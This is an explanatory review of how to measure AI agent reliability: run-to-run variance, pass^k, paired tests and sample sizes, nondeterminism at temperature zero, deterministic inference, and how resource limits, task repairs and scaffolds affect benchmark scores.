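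The best way to divide runs between tasks and repeats when estimating pass^k depends on the agent. With 400 runs and k = 4, the shop could run 100 requests four times each or 40 requests ten times each. For an agent like B, using 40 requests is better because ten runs contain 210 groups of four, and the standard error falls from 3.4 points to 2.5. For an agent like A, using 40 requests raises the standard error from 4.9 points to 7.7. A pilot of two or three runs per task is usually enough to tell which kind of agent is being tested. In Zhou and colleagues' data, such a pilot estimated ICC to within about 0.1.

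Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run variation. If a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%, so σ_w² falls to 0 but σ_b² rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. The shop would also be testing a different agent from the one it plans to use.

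### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A shop choosing between two agents needs the error of the difference between their scores. If both agents attempt the same tasks, a hard request pulls both scores down and largely cancels out. A paired analysis subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, then averages:

Var(difference) = (ω² + σ_A²/T + σ_B²/T)/n

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-task variances. Take two agents that each have an average of 60% and an ICC of 0.7, and suppose that their success rates on individual requests have a correlation of 0.9. With 100 requests, the standard errors of the difference are:

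| | One run per request | Ten runs per request |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests for each agent | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Same requests, paired analysis | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |

Repeated runs reduce error far more in a paired comparison, where both models attempt the same tasks. Pairing removes most of the between-task variance, which leaves run-to-run variation as the main source of error. Wang finds this pattern across many benchmarks and model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points without pairing or repeats. Either one alone lowers it to about 8, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. For the same total number of runs, using more tasks would still reduce error more than repeating each task, but a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, and an evaluator who has used them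 all can only add runs.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test when each agent has run each task once. It ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. If one agent alone succeeds on n₁₀ tasks and the other alone succeeds on n₀₁, the statistic is

χ² = (|n₁₀ − n₀₁| − 1)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a new prompt raises an agent's score on 100 requests from 60% to 68%. If it fixed nine requests and broke one, χ² is 4.9 and the gain is significant. If it fixed 20 and broke 12, χ² is 1.5, and the same 8-point gain could easily be luck.

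With repeated runs, the shop can use a paired bootstrap. A program draws 100 requests at random from the 100, allowing duplicates, and keeps all the runs of both agents for each one it draws. It calculates the difference in average success, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The program has to draw whole requests, because drawing individual runs would repeat the pooling mistake.

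Jarmak describes a comparison in which one coding setup led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three more runs of each setup, averaged by task, the lead was 0.0035 and no longer significant, and the difference on that one task was exactly zero. Jarmak also warns that two tasks with the same name don't always form a valid pair for comparison. In one planned experiment, one setup would have received an altered copy of the code, so subtracting one setup's scores from the other's would have mixed the difference between the agents with the difference between the copies.

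### Sample sizes

Before testing, the shop can calculate how many tasks it needs to detect a gain of size δ. Miller's formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/T + σ_B²/T) / δ²

The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents are equally good (5% significance) and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ (80% power), so the squared bracket is 7.85. To detect a 3-point gain between the two agents in the table above, the shop would need 419 requests with ten runs each, or 1,549 with one run each. The second option needs more requests but fewer runs in total, about 1,500 per agent instead of nearly 4,200.

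The formula also gives the smallest gain that a fixed benchmark can detect. In Miller's example, which has 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers this minimum from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic error: two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give an ω² of 1/12, not 1/9. The same error raises Miller's estimate of the questions needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models, with no run-to-run variation, from about 730 to 969.

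Bjarnason and colleagues ask how many passes over one fixed benchmark each agent needs. If s is the standard deviation of the score from one pass, the number of passes is

T = 2 × ((z_{α/2} + z_β) × s/δ)²

This is Miller's formula with ω² set to zero, since s² is σ_w²/n. They calculated the number for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data, at 5% significance and 80% power:

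| True gain | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of passes needed. The smallest entries are too low because the calculation assumes that the tester already knows s. If the tester has to estimate s from two passes per agent, the difference must be 4.3 standard errors to be significant, not 1.96. The tester can't estimate s from only one pass per agent.

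The table also applies only to those 500 tasks. Suppose the true difference between two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that ω² is 0.04. Even with unlimited passes over 500 tasks, an engineer couldn't reliably detect a gain of less than 2.5 points on new tasks. Detecting a 1-point gain would take more than 3,000 tasks. An engineer can therefore run an agent 36 times and establish that a new version is one point better on SWE-bench Verified without learning whether it is better at fixing software in general.

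### Related tasks and small benchmarks

All of these formulas treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks draw several tasks from one source. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. If each source supplies m tasks and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same design effect as for repeated runs.

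*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the correlation between tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, which draws on 12 software projects. The correlation was small, typically 0.03, yet 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Rewritten versions of one question are much more alike. When Qiu tested a small model on 100 maths problems, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points if every problem had its own template, and 9.2 points if there were ten templates with ten variants each. Similarly, if a shop writes ten versions of each of ten refund requests, its test set gives an amount of information much closer to that of ten different requests than 100.

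The usual remedy is to resample whole sources in the bootstrap, but this fails when there are few sources. With two projects, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other agents' public results worked much better, and three earlier agents were nearly as useful as ten.

The 1.96 rule is also unreliable on small benchmarks, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of between three and 100 questions and found the resulting intervals too narrow. Even with 100 questions, a 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap did no better. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a test, both methods give an interval of zero width, from 100% to 100%. The Wilson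 interval, an older formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100%, but it also assumes independent results, so it suits tests with one run per task. For related tasks and paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models, which had the most accurate coverage in their simulations.

### The cost of repeats

Bjarnason and colleagues concede that repeated runs are expensive, especially for universities. Testing one agent 36 times on each of 500 tasks takes 18,000 runs, which cost $1,800 at 10 cents each or $180,000 at $10 each.

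If someone only wants an average score and has unused tasks, one run per task is the best use of the money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using model calls for more questions and prompt wordings instead of repeats roughly halved the error.

A test with few passes can mislead when there are no more tasks to add and the agents are close. Suppose one agent is truly 1 point better than another on 500 tasks, and each makes a single pass, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The difference would have to reach 4.2 points to be significant. A tester would detect the better agent only about 7% of the time, and would then report a gain at least four times the real one. Jarmak recommends choosing, before the test, the smallest gain that would change the decision, and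 giving no verdict if the budget is too small to detect it. If only a 5-point gain would justify switching agents, a handful of passes is enough, compared with 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need by repeating some tasks more than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a plan that starts with a small pilot on every task, then gives most of the remaining runs to the tasks whose results vary. If an agent always succeeds on half of the shop's requests and has a 50% chance on each of the others, moving all the runs to the uncertain half would halve the run-to-run variance of the average. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the pilot uses some of the runs and a request that succeeds twice in a row may still fail the third time.

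## Experiments that repeat identical runs

Several groups have repeated identical runs many times to measure run-to-run variation and find its causes. These tests can't show how an agent handles a new date format or a new model, because the model and environment stay the same in every run.

### Ten passes over SWE-bench Verified

At KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote one of them, nano-agent, themselves, so no model had met it in training. The other, R2E-Gym, is the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it. With two temperature settings, the recommended one and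 zero, this makes 12 configurations, and each made ten passes over the tasks. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between passes, in percent:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
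| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst pass was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. (The range grows with the number of passes. For ten passes it is typically about three standard deviations, so it would be smaller in a study with only three.)

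Results on individual tasks varied far more than the total scores. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so in a typical set of five runs it solved 37% of tasks sometimes but not always. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. But the experiment's largest gain from retries, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, also came from Devstral-2, when it ran in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Consistency therefore seems to depend on the whole agent and not just on the model.

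### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

If random sampling were the only cause of variation, runs at temperature zero would be identical. In the KTH experiment, however, the standard deviation between passes did not fall at temperature zero in any of the six comparisons, and it rose in four. With only ten passes each, none of these increases is statistically significant on its own.

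Identical runs can differ because of rounding. A model computes each token's score by adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds the result after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose the computer keeps four digits. Then 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

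The order can differ from one run to the next because the load on the server varies, according to a September 2025 post by Horace He on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. To save time, the server handles requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums. The refund agent's token scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Horace He rejected the common explanation that the order varies because a GPU's many parallel processors don't always finish in the same order. According to the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the calculation usually contains no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first.

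*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes three things besides batching that can change a model's scores for the same text. A server may read a long prompt in pieces of varying size, use different routines to compute scores when reading a text than when writing it, and either reuse stored intermediate results or recalculate them, depending on how much memory is free. All of this matters for agents, which send a long and growing text back to the model at every step. The researchers tested a small Llama model in vLLM, a popular program for running models, at its default settings. The model's scores were identical in only 177 of 296 comparisons between different batches, and in 53 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing the same text.

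Most such differences have no effect, because at temperature zero they change the output only where two tokens are almost tied for the top score. But an agent writes many tokens, and one different token is enough to make two runs diverge, because the model reads it back before choosing the next. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded where pairs of runs in nano-agent first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32. All of these fall within about the first 1% of the run. Temperature zero therefore delays the first difference only a little, and the runs can still diverge for almost their whole length, which may be why it doesn't reduce the variation in scores.

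Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same task, which was to let programmers loop over the pages of Django's Paginator, a class that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, the first run began a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the second began a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file at an assumed location. It put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed the task. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

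The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to a tiny difference that compounded. That may be right, but both runs had found the correct file before one made the mistake that caused it to fail. Showing that token 94 caused the different outcomes would require restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the success rates. The researchers also expect longer tasks to vary more, for the same reason, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test scaffolds that summarise the conversation when it gets too long, as many commercial agents do.

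Newer models also produce different outcomes across identical runs at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, happens to contain such repeats. It compares agents with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should match. Their outcomes switched between success and failure on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with the model M2.7 and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. M2.7's two first attempts therefore agreed on 88.5% of tasks, which corresponds to an outcome consistency of 0.77.

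### Making inference deterministic

Engineers can remove the arithmetic differences by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. vLLM and SGLang both offer modes meant to do this. When Qin and colleagues tried vLLM's mode on the Llama model, the scores matched in every comparison. On a small Gemma model, with one of the two sets of routines they tested, the scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. With the same routines, they matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server read the prompt in pieces of different sizes. The team's own program, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that the batch and the size of the pieces cannot affect the scores, under stated assumptions about the hardware and other software. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but so far it works only on a single GPU.

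Determinism costs speed, because the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a batch of 11 requests of which only one needed a reproducible answer. All 11 had to go through the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. Newer methods recover part of the loss:

- LLM-42 checks the generated tokens with a calculation of fixed size and goes back where they differ.
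- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to control their shape, and produces 15% to 324% more output than the order-fixing approach.
- Vosti writes text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, though still more slowly than vLLM's ordinary one.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase in response time of only about 1.8%, for its developer's own system.

These figures have different baselines, so they don't show which method slows a service least. They do suggest that a deterministic service can run at more than half the speed of an ordinary one.

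It's less clear that determinism would help the shop. An agent that makes the same mistake every time is easier to debug, but the customer still doesn't get her refund. And the mistake might disappear or return if she worded her request differently.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested deterministic settings on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. Three open models ran at temperature zero with arithmetic that didn't depend on the batch. If the runs had been identical, pass^3 would have equalled pass^1, but OpenCUA had a pass^1 of 25.9% and a pass^3 of 18.0%, and the other two models had similar gaps. Some arithmetic differences may have remained, as they did in the Gemma tests. The desktop is another likely source of variation, since a window that opens half a second late gives the agent a different screenshot. Compared with ordinary sampling,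 the deterministic settings raised pass^3 by 5 to 6 points for two of the models and lowered it by about as much for the third.

### ICC on GAIA and FRAMES

Agents that search the web work in a less controlled setting than coding agents. Mustahsan and colleagues ran such agents 64 times per question in October 2025. They used GAIA and 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find facts in several documents and combine them. The last column below isn't in their paper but follows from the variances they published:

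| Test | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.62 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.64 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had higher accuracy and a higher ICC than GPT-4o, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy was real rather than due to lucky sampling. They call GPT-4o's single-run results on these questions essentially unreliable, because 70% of the variance was between runs of the same question.

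That percentage is misleading for GPT-4o, which was right only 6.6% of the time, because with so few successes there was little total variance to divide up. In absolute terms, GPT-5 varied more than twice as much between runs of the same question (a variance of 0.094, compared with 0.044), so outcome consistency ranks GPT-4o as the more consistent agent. A buyer could also have told the two agents apart from a single pass over the 26 questions, because GPT-4o's score would typically have landed within about 4 points of 6.6%, far below GPT-5's.

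On the two easier levels of GAIA, GPT-5 again had the higher ICC (0.77 and 0.75, compared with 0.56 and 0.66). The exception was FRAMES, where GPT-5 was more accurate but less consistent by both measures.

Some of the variation may come from outside the models. Runs that took longer than 120 seconds counted as failures, so a slow server could cause a failure even when the model would have answered correctly. Search results can change from day to day, and the answers were graded by another language model, o4-mini, whose grading may also vary.

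### Office and desktop work

*SaaS-Bench*, from May 2026, has agents do office work in 23 real business programs. Most of its 106 tasks take more than 100 steps, and the programs return to the same starting state before each run. No model completed even 4% of the tasks in full, so the benchmark also gives partial credit for checkpoints such as an invoice with the right date. Four models made three runs each, and their best score out of three averaged about 8 points higher than a single run's. If a task's scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is typically 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the 8-point gap suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 9 points between runs of the same task.

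Scores on some tasks varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled an employee's complaint three times and scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. In the worst run it passed no checkpoints. In the middle one it recorded the complaint and transferred the employee but got no further than the personnel system. In the best it also entered the expenses and created the follow-up tasks, and failed only in the program that handles event tickets. The environment could have contributed to this variation, because resetting it before each run does not control how quickly pages load afterwards. *SaaS-Bench* goes too far in ruling it out on the grounds that every run began from the same state.

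The benchmark's explanation for the low completion rates is that small risks of failure multiply. An agent that passes each of 12 checkpoints with a probability of 95% completes the task only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). This calculation assumes the checkpoints are independent, but the benchmark's records show that they aren't. In one bookkeeping task, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a customer as a person instead of a company, and four later checkpoints failed because of it. When failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have none, so the true completion rate should be higher than the formula gives.

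On OSWorld, GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* traces some of this to unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grading script checks, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Clearer instructions also make a task easier, so part of the rise comes from higher average success. Dividing pass^3 by pass^1 roughly corrects for this. The ratio went from 0.79 to 0.85 for GPT-5 and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Claude, but stayed at about 0.7 for Kimi, which solved more tasks but did not become more consistent.

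An overall score can completely hide variation between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on menus, buttons and other parts of web pages. Working from screenshots, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but the result changed on 48 tasks, with 24 going from success to failure and 24 from failure to success.

### Models from late 2026

The strongest recent models still vary, and not always in the order that their scores would suggest. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took five runs per model on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 from a public leaderboard. They treated the earliest run as the recorded result and counted how many of its successes failed at least once in the other runs:

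| Model | Tasks passed in the recorded run | Of these, failed at least once later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |

Altogether, 68 of the 180 recorded successes (38%) were followed by at least one failure when the task was run four more times. The success rate of a single run could still be high. If all those tasks had a success rate of 89%, the chance of four more successes in a row would be only 63%, so about 37% would fail at least once.

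*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. The standard deviation of an agent's score between runs of the same task averaged 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Across all runs, Opus 5.5 earned full credit 26.6% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 23.4%, so a single attempt by Opus 5.5 is slightly more likely to succeed on a task picked at random. The paper recommends Opus 5.5 to users who can check several attempts, but its recommendation of GPT-6 Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right is therefore doubtful. GPT-6 Astra's consistency is an advantage when users can find out beforehand which tasks it handles well and give the others to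 a human.

Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but its total score varied the least, at ± 0.4, because its good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark with 32 applications, calls its predecessor, Fable 5, the most stable model because its total, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.004 over three passes. Good and bad runs may have cancelled out there too. The totals of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025, far more than the 0.001 that separated them in the ranking.

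Noise of this size matters more when the agents' scores are close. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write fast physics simulations. Across three runs, an Opus model produced a correct program with at least half the reference speed on 64% to 66% of tasks, and a GPT model did so on 38% to 42%, so one run of each would have been enough to rank them correctly.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested six pairings of a coding agent and an open model, running each pairing 52 times on the task of improving a predictive model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 across repeated runs of one pairing. At that level of variation, the worst pairing would beat the best in roughly one out of four single-run comparisons. Rankings were also unstable in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance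 Optimization* (2026), which ran nine agents three times on each of 65 tasks. Depending on the agent, between 23% and 51% of the tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another.

Measurements of instability can also vary from one set of runs to the next. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. Results on most tasks hardly changed, but 22 tasks (25%) switched between failure, partial credit and success. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. The researchers then ran 50 of the same tasks five more times with the same settings. Based on the first set of runs, about 13 should have switched, but 23 did. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of runs, but it is rather large for chance alone. Something they couldn't hold constant,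 such as the provider's servers, may have changed between the two sets.

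## Experiments that change the hardware, scaffold or test files

An agent's score also depends on conditions that nobody set out to test. Two laboratories can run the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and get different scores because one gave the agent more memory or time. Several experiments in 2026 measured such effects.

### Memory and processor limits

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks, each with its own software environment, human-written solution and tests. Each task also specifies an amount of processor power and memory. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on a cluster of cloud servers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the mismatch to how the servers enforced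 the tasks' processor and memory limits.

Each run takes place in a container, an isolated environment with two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is how much memory the server reserves for the container, and the kill threshold is the amount at which the server shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the task specified. If a task specified 2 GB, the server would shut down a container that briefly needed 2.1 GB, even if the agent was about to finish. The provider behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

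Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits to three times the specification | 5.8% to 2.1% | up about 2 points, within noise |
| Three times the specification to no limits | 2.1% to 0.5% | up almost 4 points |
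| Whole range | 5.8% to 0.5% | up 6 points |

According to Anthropic, most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, but the totals are not enough to confirm this. With the limits tripled, errors fell by 3.7 points and successes rose by about 2, so roughly half of the runs that no longer crashed may have succeeded. Tripling the limits may have improved the success rate, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

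Beyond three times the specification, fewer crashes can't explain the improvement, because success rose by more than twice as much as errors fell. The extra memory let agents use methods that were impossible before. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Some models first install Python's usual data-science libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both methods are reasonable, but the memory limit determines which succeeds.

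Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. Scores rose with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline, probably because these tasks need less memory. If runs varied as much as they did in the KTH experiment, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point, so chance could explain the increase.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers specify both the guaranteed resource allocation and the kill threshold for every task, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill threshold of three times the guaranteed allocation met this criterion.

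### Repairing the tasks

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited all 89 tasks and found that 28 needed repair, some for more than one fault. Sixteen had instructions that didn't match the tests, twelve had broken because software packages or web pages changed after the benchmark's release, and eight had environments or resource limits that kept a correct solution from running reliably.

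Language-model agents did much of the search for faulty tasks. They examined each task's files, past runs and user reports, suggested a repair and reran the known solution. Human maintainers then decided what to change. This review was necessary because the audit's published accuracy figures imply that the agents found 20 of the 28 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 15 others.

The maintainers released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1 in May 2026, and Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the two versions. On five tasks, the average pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task whose old tests had accepted wrong solutions because a broken build left them without a correct answer to compare against.

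The repairs raised some agents' total scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking mostly unchanged. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A high correlation is easier to reach when agents differ widely in strength, as these did, and it can stay high even if agents with similar scores swap places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which had the largest gain in Terminal-Bench's announcement (2026), climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. Run-to-run variation probably also caused some of the changes in rank.

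A fault in the task environment can affect one scaffold but not others. The task environments lacked procps, a standard package of Linux tools, which made the Claude Code scaffold crash. The AI company Z.ai installed the package and made other repairs. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai found that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Time limits

More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. To test the effect of the time limit, Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times as long. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. With more time, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

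Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Whether speed should count depends on the job. A customer waiting in a chat for a refund cares about it, but an engineer who leaves an agent to repair software overnight may not.

Later in 2026, version 4.0 removed most of the time pressure. Following Anthropic's method, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed and chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the latest models solved every time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. Its leaderboard entry used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A limit that doesn't affect one agent's score can still lower another's,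 so maintainers have to recheck limits when new models appear.

### Scaffolds compared with models

Studies disagree about whether the scaffold or the model matters more. On the scientific problems in *DeltaScience* (2026), switching scaffolds with the same model raised the score by 11.0 points, while switching models in the same scaffold raised it by only 5 or 6. The scaffold difference was still 8.6 points after the researchers excluded runs that had timed out, so speed wasn't the main reason for it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the opposite with eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

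These results are compatible because each depends on what the researchers chose to compare. One model swap in *DeltaScience* was between HY4 and the related HY4 Flash, which are likely to be closer in performance than the best and worst of eight models.

A more balanced experiment ran every combination of five open models and five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) attributes 58% of the variance in average scores to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to particular pairings that worked unusually well or badly, and the remaining 18% to reruns. On the two kinds of task that required an answer to a question or calculation, scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer, by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. On the questions answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

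Small tests can make a chance difference between scaffolds look like a real one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved ten of 15 tau-bench retail tasks in one scaffold and six in another, with one run per task in each. That difference isn't statistically significant. With a net difference of four tasks, McNemar's statistic with continuity correction can't exceed 2.25, and significance at the 5% level requires 3.84.

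The scaffold also limits what a leaderboard can reveal about models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences and not the particular conditions of a test. For complete agents, this reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on nine benchmarks. For the underlying models, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

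σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks no longer appears, so only testing in more scaffolds can raise this limit. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. They still give the shop good reason to test a model in its own scaffold before trusting a leaderboard's ranking.

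### Configurations compared with reruns

Users can also change an agent without rewriting its scaffold, for example by giving it better instructions or more time. In their 432 configurations, Wiedmann and colleagues varied five things:

- how much the agent knew about the task
- whether it reasoned before acting and kept that reasoning
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer
- how much time it had
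- which of three Qwen models it used

For each task, the agent had to choose whether to use a specialist scientific model and, if so, how to operate it. The researchers calculated ICC by configuration instead of by task, using the three tasks on which the specialist model was better than the agent's own. Differences between configurations accounted for 39.4% of the variance in scores across all completed runs, and differences between reruns accounted for the rest. The configurations' share was 46.1% when they counted only genuine attempts, defined as runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin.

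Runs that never make a genuine attempt distort the split because variance depends on squared distances from the average. Suppose four runs of one configuration score 0.75, and the fifth uses the wrong specialist model and scores −3. (The measure for one task, estimating the redshift of galaxies, has no lower limit.) The average is 0 and the variance is 2.25, so the configuration looks erratic, even though the other four runs have a variance of zero.

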